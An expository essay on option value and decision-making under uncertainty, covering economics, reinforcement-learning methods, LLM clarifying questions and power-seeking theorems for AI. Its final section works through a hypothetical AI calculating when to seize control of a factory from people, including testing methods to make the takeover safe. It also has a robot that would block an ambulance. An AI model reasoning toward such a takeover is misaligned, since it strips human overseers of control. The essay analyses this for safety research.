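Economists first studied this problem in decisions about the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that could be preserved or irreversibly developed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner can postpone building the road but can't restore the forests after building it.

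Henry proved that replacing each uncertain benefit with its average leads to irreversible choices more often than is optimal, even if the planner isn't averse to risk. Using the average leaves out the value of being able to choose differently after learning more.

Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it for a decision with two periods, where the planner learns the truth before the second. Suppose that the planner doesn't commit in the first period, and let U(a, m) be the value of later choice a if candidate m is true. Then

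quasi-option value = Σₘ w(m) · maxₐ U(a, m) − maxₐ Σₘ w(m) · U(a, m)

The first term is the value of choosing after the news and the second is the value of choosing without it. The difference is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem.

For the developer, the first term is ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6. The second is 2, because a developer who had reserved the plot but heard no news would build anyway. The quasi-option value is therefore 4.

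Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain how to use this number as a correction, like a tax on development. Using averages alone, the developer would value building now at 2 and reserving the plot at 2 − 1 = 1, and so would build. Subtracting the quasi-option value of 4 from the value of building now gives −2, which is less than 1, so the developer correctly waits.

The quasi-option value doesn't settle the decision by itself. If the probability of a station is 0.9, the quasi-option value is 10.8 − 10 = 0.8, which is less than the deposit. The developer should then build now, because the expected profit is 10, compared with 9.8 from waiting. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, not that irreversible actions are always wrong. A. Myrick Freeman criticized them, arguing that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann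 reply that he confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which in this case is 9.8 − 10 = −0.2.

A similar measure comes from the theory of business investment, where Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to invest with a financial option to buy a share. Their option value is how much an investor gains from being able to invest now or later instead of now or never. For the developer at even odds, it is 5 − 2 = 3. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0, because the developer wouldn't wait even if allowed to. Traeger shows that this measure and quasi-option value are equal only in special cases, although Fisher had argued that they are equivalent. Quasi-option value is what the news is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net gain from being able to wait for it.

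### What an option needs

Option value depends on three conditions, and if any one of them fails, the developer shouldn't pay the deposit.

The first is that information will arrive later. If the railway company never announced its plans, a developer who paid the deposit would still build at even odds, for an expected profit of 2 − 1 = 1, and would do better to build now. A chapter on quasi-option value by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise treats the chance to learn as essential. The information must also be good enough to change the decision. Suppose that the developer will hear only a rumour, which is right with probability r. If r is above 0.6, the developer should build after a favourable rumour and give up after an unfavourable one, so the deposit is worth

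½ × (20r − 8) − 1 = 10r − 5

This is more than the 2 from building now only if r is above 0.7.

Second, the developer must be able to act on the information. If the only available builder retires before the announcement, the deposit is a loss of 1 in both candidate models.

Finally, the choice must be hard to undo. If a developer who built now could get all the money back when no station came, building now would be worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6, which is better than paying the deposit. The deposit is better only if the developer would lose more than 2 by getting out. Giving up the plot must also be hard to undo, because nobody would need to reserve a plot that would still be for sale after the announcement.

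### When the agent can learn only by building

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently from information that an agent can get only by starting the development. In the second case, uncertainty can be a reason to do something irreversible.

Suppose no railway announcement is due, and the main uncertainty is whether anyone wants to live in the area. The developer can build a tenth of the flats to find out, and nobody else wants the plot. If demand is good, the first flats earn 1.2 and the rest earn 10.8, for a total of 12. If it is bad, the developer loses 0.8 and stops. If the probability of good demand is 0.3, building everything now is worth 20 × 0.3 − 8 = −2, but building a tenth first is worth 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 3.04.

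Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where drilling exploratory wells is probably the only way to find out how much there is. But they think most environmental cases are different. Biologists can study whether the plants in a forest have medicinal uses without anyone cutting it down. When development is the only way to learn, the best amount of development depends on how much is needed to get the information. If building on a tenth of the flats is enough, uncertainty is a reason to build on that tenth but not the rest.

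### Menus and uncertain tastes

An agent can also be uncertain about what it will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Suppose a diner is booking a restaurant for next week. One restaurant serves only fish, one only pasta, and one both. The diner is equally likely to want fish or pasta, and will value the preferred dish at 10 and the other at 4.

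A diner who knew they would want fish would value the larger menu as much as the fish restaurant. But the uncertain diner values the larger menu at 10 and each of the other restaurants at ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. If each future taste is a candidate model, the larger menu works like the developer's deposit. If the restaurant with the larger menu charges 1 more than the others, it is worth 9 to the uncertain diner and is still the best choice, although it is optimal in neither candidate model.

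Kreps worked in the opposite direction, from preferences about menus to beliefs about future tastes. He assumed that a person considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and allowed the combination of two menus to be strictly better than either. He also assumed that if adding a dish wouldn't improve a menu, it wouldn't improve a larger version of that menu either. He proved that such a person chooses as if they valued menu A at

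Σₛ maxₓ u(x, s)

where s runs over a set of possible future tastes, x runs over the items in A, and u(x, s) is the value of item x under taste s, including any weight on that taste. The person doesn't have to mention their future tastes, or even think about them.

In Kreps's theory, different sets of future tastes can explain the same preferences. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, made the set essentially unique by considering a richer range of choices. They also allowed people to prefer a smaller menu, which Kreps's theory rules out because it assumes people will always choose the item they value most when the time comes. For example, someone on a diet who expects to give in to temptation might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert.

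### When better information makes people less flexible

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that an agent expecting better information should keep more options open in some decisions but not in others.

In all-or-nothing choices like the developer's, better information later is never a reason to build sooner. Building now is worth 2 however accurate that information is, while better information can raise the value of waiting but never lower it.

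Epstein also considers a planner who can pave over any fraction of some farmland to build highways, and can pave more later. The planner should pave less now if better information is coming, because the planner can then keep or pave the remaining farmland depending on whether the news favours farms or highways.

Saving money is less straightforward. Suppose a person has 100 to spend over three periods. Money saved in the first period keeps its value until the second. Money saved in the second is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter of its value by the third. Money spent in the first period is gone, so saving more keeps more options open. Should the person save more in the first period if they will learn the return at the start of the second period instead of the third?

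The best amount to save in the first period depends on relative risk aversion, which here is the percentage by which the value of a little extra consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. The table shows this amount for three levels of risk aversion. The person maximises expected total utility, and c is consumption in one period.

| Relative risk aversion | Utility in each period | Savings without early news | Savings with early news |
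|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2√c | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | log c | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | −1/c | 71.1 | 70.3 |

These results follow Epstein's general rule that better information raises savings when relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers them when it is above 1 and has no effect when it is 1. Better information lets the person use their savings better, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the later periods better for any given amount of savings, so the person can afford to spend more now. These two effects cancel out when risk aversion is 1, because the person then divides their savings equally between the last two periods whatever the return is.

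Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, better information about the price leads the firm to order fewer machines, because it can adjust by hiring. If they can't, the firm may order more.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that better information favours flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognised. A sufficient condition is that the information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. In the savings example, a person with a risk aversion of ½ who saves x gains about 0.15√x in expected utility from the early news, so the news is worth more to someone who has saved more. With a risk aversion of 2, the gain is about 0.42/x, which falls as savings rise.

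## Experiments with learned agents

The traveller and the developer knew the candidate models and could work out the best policy by hand. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no list of candidates. It trains in a limited number of situations and then has to act in new ones, where several models may fit its experience equally well. Researchers have tested what such agents do, and whether they do better when their training takes the uncertainty into account.

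### How training can favour the wrong policy

In the zookeeper example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can use the map or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time, so it should peek if it misreads more than one new map in 20. Standard training teaches it to use the map, because with enough practice it can read the map of every training zoo without error, which makes peeking second best in each one. If it then misreads one new map in five, it finds the otters in only 80% of new zoos. More practice in the same zoos won't help, because peeking remains second best there.

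The paper that uses the zookeeper as an illustration also includes an experiment with a similar problem. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must choose one of ten labels, such as "shirt" or "coat". A correct guess ends the round. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again with the same picture, up to 20 times. The agent was trained on 10,000 pictures and then tested on new ones.

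Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with DQN, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. When the agent's first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step, because the picture hadn't changed and the best label in training had depended only on the picture. The researchers also tested an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake, and one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on the new ones.

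Suppose the agent thinks a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.64, a pullover with 0.16, a coat with 0.16 and a dress with 0.04. Process of elimination makes no mistakes if the picture shows a shirt, one if it shows a pullover, two if it shows a coat and three if it shows a dress. On average it makes 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.6 mistakes, and no other policy makes fewer.

An agent without memory can't eliminate anything, so it should randomise. If it guesses label y with probability π(y) each time, it makes 1/π(y) − 1 mistakes on average when y is correct. Its overall average is therefore

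Σ p(y) ÷ π(y) − 1

where p(y) is the probability that y is correct. Making π(y) slightly larger reduces this at a rate of p(y) ÷ π(y)². At the best policy the rate must be the same for every label, since otherwise the agent could gain by guessing one label more often and another less. So π(y) must be proportional to the square root of p(y). Here the square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the agent should guess "shirt" 4/9 of the time.

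| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| "Shirt" every time, up to 20 guesses | 7.2 |
| At random, in proportion to the probabilities | 3 |
| At random, in proportion to their square roots | 2.24 |
| "Shirt" first, then any of the four at random | 1.44 |
| Process of elimination | 0.6 |

Process of elimination involves no mismatch. If the picture does show a shirt, the agent's first guess is right and it never makes a second, so the policy is optimal in that candidate, as with the original pump. For the same reason, the policy earns no more in training than repeating the first guess, so the training reward gives the agent no reason to learn it. The zookeeper's case does involve a mismatch, and the worse policy earns more in training.

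Many methods reward some randomness in training, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can fail badly. In one example, an agent makes 30 choices between left and right, and the reward lies at the end of either the all-left path or the all-right path. If the agent misses it, it starts again. The best policy without memory is to choose the first direction by a coin toss and then keep going the same way, which succeeds on half of attempts. If the agent instead turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later choice, its chance of success per attempt falls to ½ × 0.9²⁹, or about 2.4%. The agent should randomise only where it is uncertain, but a general reward for randomness applies to every choice.

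### LEEP and the Procgen games

Ghosh and colleagues also propose a training method called LEEP, which approximates the posterior by resampling. It draws four new sets at random from a set of training levels, with some levels repeated and others missing, and treats each new set as a candidate model. It then trains one policy on each.

LEEP combines the four policies into one by taking the highest probability that any of them assigns to each action, then rescaling these maximums to sum to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the other three with probability 0.2, the highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left with probability 0.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.53. During training, LEEP also penalizes each policy for differing from the combined one.

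The penalty matters because combining policies that are each optimal in one candidate can't always produce the action that is best on average (Proposition B.2). The penalty can push all four policies towards a compromise that none would have learned alone. With a large enough penalty and perfect optimisation, the result is the best memoryless policy for the four sampled candidates.

The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new game levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. The comparison was with PPO, the standard algorithm that LEEP itself uses to train each policy, and both methods had the same total amount of play. The paper reports that LEEP did better on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about equally well on BigFish. An appendix gives scores on the test levels after 25 million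 steps of training:

| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 | 2.84 | 3.89 | 1.68 |
| PPO with memory | 5.25 | 2.83 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| LEEP without the penalty | 5.78 | 3.3 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| LEEP | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

At this point LEEP is clearly ahead only on Maze and Heist. The gain on Dodgeball appears in the paper's longer training curves.

Memory alone didn't help. PPO with memory could identify its training level more than 99% of the time, so training presented almost no uncertainty that it could learn to resolve. Four policies without the penalty scored higher than PPO on Maze but lower than LEEP. Averaging the four policies' probabilities, instead of taking the highest, also lowered the Maze score. With only 50 training levels, PPO's test score on Maze fell below a random policy's during training, while LEEP's did not.

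These comparisons suggest that the penalty and the resampling both contribute to the gain. They don't show how close LEEP comes to the Bayes-optimal policy, because nobody has calculated that policy for Maze. There are reasons to expect a considerable gap. LEEP's policies have no memory, so they can't use a process of elimination, and Ghosh and colleagues call four samples a crude approximation.

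### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

LEEP's agents could practise in the training levels, but in offline reinforcement learning an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out until its training is over. Most methods for this problem are conservative, meaning they penalise actions the recordings don't cover or avoid planning far ahead.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, argue that conservatism is often a mistake. Their first test has two slot machine arms and 100 rounds. The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the recorded data covers only that arm. A sufficiently conservative agent plays the first arm throughout and expects 50. Suppose that every probability of payment is equally likely for the second arm. An agent told the true probability would play the better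 arm and expect ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625 per round, or 62.5 in total, so learning about the second arm can raise the expected total by at most 12.5.

The researchers trained an agent to do well on average across many models of the second arm. It learned to try that arm first and then settle on whichever arm seemed better. This agent earned slightly less than the conservative one when the second arm was worse, and more when the second arm was better. Its policy is mismatched in the same way as trying the risky arm and leaving it after a failure.

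For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues developed NEUBAY. It trains 100 neural networks on the recordings to predict what follows any action, and treats them as equally probable candidates. The agent practises in imagined runs. For each run, the method draws one network and keeps it fixed, as in the mixture. The agent has a memory, so it can learn to infer during a run which kind of world it is in. The run ends early if the networks' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recordings.

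The tests covered 33 sets of recordings of simulated robots. NEUBAY had the best average score so far on seven of them, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Averaged over each group of tasks, however, it did worse than the best conservative method that also learned a model:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
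| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects (Adroit) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding the way through a maze (AntMaze) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

As the slot machine example suggests, NEUBAY did relatively well when the recordings showed poor behaviour. It also did relatively well when they covered a fair range of situations. On 15 sets of recordings with better behaviour but narrow coverage, it was among the best methods on only three. Ni and colleagues attribute these weaker results to inaccurate models. If all 100 networks are wrong in the same way, the true model isn't among the candidates, and averaging over them can't correct the error.

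NEUBAY is structurally much closer to the Bayes-optimal policy than LEEP, because it averages over whole runs in fixed candidates and its agent has memory. To test whether the memory mattered, the researchers trained agents that saw only the current state. The average score fell from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four maze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, and from 80.1 to 75.8 on the first group of walking tasks. On the second group it rose from 64.7 to 66.8, so NEUBAY's success there didn't come from learning during the run. Using five candidate networks instead of 100 also lowered the average on the first group of walking tasks, to 65.9.

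### A reward for uncertainty

The method in *EUBRL* is for agents that can experiment as they go. It plans with the averaged model, which on its own gives no value to information, and makes up for this by changing the reward. If u is the agent's uncertainty about an action, as a fraction of the maximum, the planner uses

(1 − u) × expected reward + u × uncertainty

An agent that knows little about an action mostly seeks to reduce its uncertainty, and one that knows a lot mostly seeks reward.

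Suppose one arm is known to pay 0.5 and the agent's estimate for a second arm stays at 0.3. Its uncertainty u about the second arm is 1/√n after n tries, with a maximum of 1. After two tries u is 0.71, and the formula gives 0.29 × 0.3 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.59, so the agent tries the second arm again. After three tries the formula gives 0.46, and the agent returns to the first arm. It would stop after three tries whether it expected to play ten more rounds or ten thousand, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would explore more if it had longer to use what it learned.

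Despite this, the method works well on standard tests. On the Chain task it earned an average of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for posterior sampling and 3,078 for the averaged model without the extra reward. On Loop, another small test of exploration, it earned 395, compared with 377 and 233. It also did well on LazyChain, a new task in which the agent starts in the middle of a row of states and can move or do nothing. With 21 states, the agent loses 9 in reward on the way to either end, then gains 9 at the left end or 19 at the right. An agent that has tried only the left end has gained nothing overall, and may conclude that it should stay still.

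BEETLE, a 2006 planner that works directly on the Bayes-adaptive problem, has the lowest score on Chain in the paper, 1,754. It is the method designed most directly to find the Bayes-optimal policy, yet the best score came from a method that replaces that policy with a simple formula. This can happen because Chain is a single environment, and a policy that is best on average can do badly in one environment, as in the dead pump example. An agent's score in one environment therefore can't show whether it follows a Bayes-optimal policy.

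*EUBRL* also proves that the method can fail if the agent's prior is confidently wrong. If the prior strongly favours the worse of two arms, the agent can keep playing that arm forever. A Bayes-optimal agent with such a prior could also get stuck, like Rothschild's sellers.

### Language models and clarifying questions

People who ask an AI assistant for help often leave out important details. An assistant that doesn't know what the person wants may do better to ask first, even though it would start work at once if it knew, whatever the task was. If starting work counts as a separate step from choosing the task, this is a unanimity failure, like taking the detour to read the signpost.

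*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on shopping, coding and professional work. A second model played the user, starting with a vague request for a precise task. For instance, it said "I need something to keep him busy" when the target was a toy excavator. The tested model could ask questions for up to 15 turns before starting work. After each turn, the researchers had it rank 15 possible tasks in a separate conversation to measure its beliefs about the user's task.

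When the assistants decided to start, they ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional cases and 32% of coding cases. Picking at random would give 7%. People in the same position reached 48%. The paper describes this as better than every model, although one model reached 54% on the vaguest shopping requests and another reached 61% on the vaguest coding requests.

GPT-5.4 started work after one or two turns on average in all three settings, and its answers to the ranking question showed that it had learned almost nothing from the conversation. Its first choice was right in 13% of the shopping cases. Asking more questions wasn't enough by itself, since Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, took six to eight turns and was right in 16%. Each turn lowers the researchers' score by 0.02, and moving the right task up one place in the ranking raises it by 1.5 ÷ 14 = 0.107.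 So a question is worth asking if it moves the right task up by more than about a fifth of a place on average.

The time each model took to start barely varied with the kind of task. This looks more like a fixed tendency than a calculation of the next answer's value. But the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they may do better with more reasoning.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found similar differences between models in longer office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions, the first came about halfway through the work on average.

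A model's written reasoning is weak evidence that it is exploring. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used another model to rate how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore, then compared the ratings with the models' choices. For reasoning models, the ratings did not correlate with two measures of how new the choices were, and correlated only weakly with a third.

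### Comparing a model with the best policy

Unlike these tests, *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) compares an agent's choices with the Bayes-optimal ones, using a task simple enough to solve exactly. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by a fixed factor below 1, or commit to a box and end the game.

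Suppose the factor is 0.8 and three boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Committing to the first box is worth 0.5. If the agent checks it instead, half the time it finds the prize and gets 0.8. Otherwise the other two boxes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and one more check reveals where the prize is, for a reward of 0.8² = 0.64. This is more than the 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 expected from committing without the second check. Checking first is therefore worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.64 = 0.72. An agent that knew where the prize was would commit at once and get 1, so checking is an action mismatch. Ding and colleagues prove that the best policy is to commit when some box has a probability above the factor, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

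Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, reportedly makes the Bayes-optimal choices when it is given the probabilities. The reported results don't show how it arrives at them. It might compare the values of its future choices, or it might check until it is nearly sure, and the two methods often agree in this task.

In more realistic tasks, the model has to estimate the probabilities itself. In one task, the model can answer a factual question from memory or look it up first, which again multiplies the reward by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.8 and the model has a 75% chance of being right after looking it up, it should look it up when its chance of being right from memory is below 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Ding and colleagues found that models didn't behave optimally in such tasks, either with ordinary prompts or after reinforcement learning, but chose better when the prompt included estimates of the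 probabilities.

On the factual questions, the average gap between the models' stated confidence and their actual accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the stated confidence to fit past accuracy reduced the gap to 0.029. A model whose confidence is off by 0.6 will often look things up at the wrong times, even if it weighs the pros and cons of each lookup perfectly.

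## What uncertainty does to arguments that agents will seek power

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often argue that agents with almost any goal will seek power, because power would help them achieve it. This is a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Several theorems formalize the argument, but the best known concerns agents that know which model is true. An agent that must weigh several candidate models can behave quite differently.

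### What the theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines which actions are optimal in MDPs with a fixed, known layout as the reward function varies. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left road leads to a mill, where the robot will stay for good. The right road leads to a square, from which it can go on to a bakery or a forge and stay there. The mill, bakery and forge earn 10, 4 and 1 per step in some order, and the robot knows which earns which. If it is very patient, only the place where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and the right road is optimal in the four where the mill doesn't earn 10.

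The optimality probability of an action is the probability that some optimal policy takes it, when we draw the reward function at random. If the six assignments are equally likely, the right road has an optimality probability of 2/3 and the left road 1/3.

Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

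Here R is a reward function, V*_R(s) is the most total reward an agent can get from state s under R, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. For a very patient robot, the square has a POWER of 8 and the mill has a POWER of 5. The square's is 8 because the better of the bakery and the forge gives a reward of 10 in four of the six assignments and 4 in the other two.

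These figures depend on treating the six assignments as equally likely. To avoid relying on a particular distribution, Turner and colleagues take any distribution over reward functions and consider every version of it produced by rearranging the rewards among the states. They say that one action tends to be optimal over another if it has the higher probability of being optimal in at least as many versions as the other does. The proof pairs off the versions by swapping rewards. When the mill has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the bakery's makes the right road better. Every assignment that favours the left road therefore has a partner that favours the right, so the left road cannot be favoured in more assignments than the right.

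The theorem requires a symmetry in which swapping some pairs of states turns everything the agent can do after the less flexible action into something it can do after the more flexible one. The agent must also have no way to reach the states beyond these two actions except by taking one of them. This second condition would fail if the robot could return to the fork and take another road.

A broader version for very patient agents counts only the states or cycles in which the agent can end up. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's actual score.

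Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say their results don't prove this about future AI systems. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs that the agent can fully observe, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal.

### The observer's uncertainty and the agent's

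The distribution over reward functions in these theorems represents what an observer believes about the agent. The robot at the fork knows what the mill, the bakery and the forge are worth, but the observer doesn't, and so predicts that the robot will probably turn right.

Suppose instead that the robot itself doesn't know which of the six assignments is true and will never find out. Only the mean reward of each place then matters, and since every mean is 5, the robot is indifferent between the two roads. The square is worth 5 to the robot, although the square's POWER is still 8. If the robot will learn the assignment on reaching the square, the square is worth 8 and the robot goes right.

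POWER is therefore the average, across reward functions, of the best value achievable under each one. An agent could expect this much if it learned its reward function before acting. An agent that must act without knowing its reward function can expect at most the highest average value that a single policy achieves across all of them. For the robot at the square, the difference of 3 between these two amounts is the value of perfect information.

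The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents the probability distribution over rewards as the agent's own credences. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates the two readings. He points out that if the probabilities belong to the agent, it maximises expected reward under them, and the number of permutations that favour an action has no further effect on what it does. If they belong to an observer, the count is a claim about how easily the designers or the environment could have given the agent different rewards.

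The first reading also uses the wrong quantity. Even if an agent is certain that one of its actions is optimal, it doesn't follow that it should take any particular one unless it knows which is optimal. Ghosh and colleagues also showed that a policy that is very probably optimal can do worse on average than acting at random.

Uncertainty about how the world works raises the same difficulty. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery. One of a buyer's possible policies is to pick the ticket that will win, but few people would call this the power to win. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 pays 1,000. If we find the best policy for each possible winning ticket and average the results, the lottery is worth 1,000, but a buyer who doesn't know the winning ticket can expect only 1 on average.

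They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policies that the agent knows how to find. In their example, an agent can go left, to a state with two final places beyond it, or right, to a state with three. The state on the right offers a huge number of actions. One leads to the first place, another leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third. If each place's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of three places is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3. An agent that knows all the actions therefore gains more power by going right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can reach only one place on the right, worth 1/2 on average, so it gains more by going left.

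### Seeking power only when unsure

An agent that is unsure which candidate model is true might not seek power, even if the optimal policy in every one of those models does. It might also seek power when the optimal policy in none of them does.

For the second, suppose a delivery robot has a parcel that is equally likely to belong at the hospital or the school. Its owner will radio the address in an hour. A one-way road leads to each building, and a third road leads to a hub from which the robot can still reach either one. Delivering the parcel to the right building is worth 10, delivering it to the wrong one is worth 0, and going through the hub subtracts 1.

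| Policy | Parcel is for the hospital | Parcel is for the school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the hospital | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Straight to the school | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Wait at the hub, then deliver to the address | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A robot that knew the address would go straight there and give up access to the other building. Neither candidate-optimal policy visits the hub, which is the most powerful position available, but the uncertain robot accepts a loss to go there. Option value is the reason for this action mismatch.

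The theorem about optimal actions doesn't apply to this choice, because the robot can reach either building without going through the hub. Turner and colleagues warn that seeking POWER can be a detour. In one of their environments, an action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 has an optimality probability of 1/3, while another that leads to a POWER of 2/3 has an optimality probability of 2/3. POWER depends on the mean of the best achievable values, so a few reward functions with high achievable values can raise it, while optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal. In the hub example, going to the hub has an optimality probability of zero.

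The robot's behaviour here is harmless, and some researchers want to encourage it. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies a game in which a human tells an AI system its objective only after it has started to act. Until then, the system's best policy is to maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives, which discourages irreversible actions such as breaking expensive equipment. Turner also proposes penalising an agent for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. He hopes that an agent that can still pursue many random goals can also still pursue the right one.

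The same kind of uncertainty could lead to worse behaviour if the best way to keep options open were to take something other people need. If neither candidate model gave any weight to an ambulance, the robot would be just as willing to accept a loss of 1 to go to the hub when going there meant blocking the ambulance.

### Seeking power only when sure

For the other inference, suppose an AI agent could try to take control of a factory by either of two methods. One would give it control, worth 10, and the other would wreck the factory, worth −20. The agent thinks each method is equally likely to be the one that works. Leaving people in charge is worth 3.

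| Policy | Method 1 works | Method 2 works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use method 1 | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Use method 2 | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| Leave people in charge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test the methods, then use the one that works | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the agent can't run a test, it leaves people in charge, although it would seize control if it knew which of the candidate models was true, whichever one that was. This is an action mismatch. As in the miners case, it becomes a unanimity failure if the agent must commit to seizing control or not before it chooses a method.

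The agent's restraint depends on not knowing which method works and having no good way to find out. If method 1 works with probability p, using it is worth 30p − 20, which is more than the 3 from restraint when p is above 23/30, or about 0.77. If a perfect test lowers the payoff by 1, the agent runs it and then seizes control, for a total of 9. A perfect test would be worth running even if it lowered the payoff by up to 7. If a test that lowers the payoff by 1 is right with probability r, running it and using the method it picks is worth 30r − 21, so the test is worth running when r is above 0.8.

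Uncertainty can therefore make an agent more or less likely to seek power. The agent is less likely to seek power when a mistake would be very bad for it and it can't find out more first. When it can find out the answer, it is more likely to gain options, or to gather information that makes a takeover safe. Even if the agent would seek power in every candidate model, we can infer that it would also do so under uncertainty only if one complete policy is optimal in all of them. For example, if method 1 worked in both candidates and the candidates differed only in what the factory produced, the agent could use method 1.

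### Applying the theorem to the mixture

An obvious fix is to apply the theorem to the mixture instead of to each candidate model. The Bayes-optimal policy is optimal in the mixture, so a theorem about optimal policies should cover it.

When the agent can't learn anything, the repair works. The factory example without the test is equivalent to a single MDP in which using either method earns −5 and leaving people in charge earns 3. Seizing control is optimal in two of the three ways to assign these rewards to the three options. In either candidate, where the rewards are 10, −20 and 3, it is optimal in four of the six ways. So the theorem holds for the mixture and for the candidates, with the same majority of 2/3. But with the actual rewards, seizing control is optimal in each candidate and not in the mixture. An observer who knew only that the agent was optimal in some known MDP would wrongly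 predict that this agent will seize control.

The repair is harder when the agent can learn. The states of the mixture are then hyperstates, which include the agent's beliefs, and there may be infinitely many of them, while the theorem requires a finite number. Even with finitely many, the theorem counts permutations that assign values no pair of candidates could produce. For example, being at the hospital is worth 10 to the delivery robot if it knows the parcel belongs there, 0 if it knows that it doesn't, and 5 if it is unsure. One permutation swaps the 10 with the 5. Being at the hospital while unsure would then be worth 10, although the robot would get 5 or 0 on finding out the truth, for an average of 2.5.

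A safer approach is to swap whole places, in the same way in every candidate, and leave the beliefs alone. Consider again the robot choosing between the mill on the left and the bakery or forge on the right. It is unsure what each place is worth, but will find out just after the fork whichever way it goes. Then

value of left = average over candidates of (mill)

value of right = average over candidates of (better of bakery and forge)

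Suppose the left road is better for this robot. Now swap the mill's reward with the bakery's in every candidate. Going right is now worth at least as much as going left was before the swap, since the robot can always choose the bakery. Going left is now worth only what the bakery was before, which is no more than going right was. So the right road is now better. Every uncertain robot that prefers the left therefore has a partner that prefers the right, and the count gives the same result as it did for robots that knew their rewards. The same argument works if neither road gives the robot any information.

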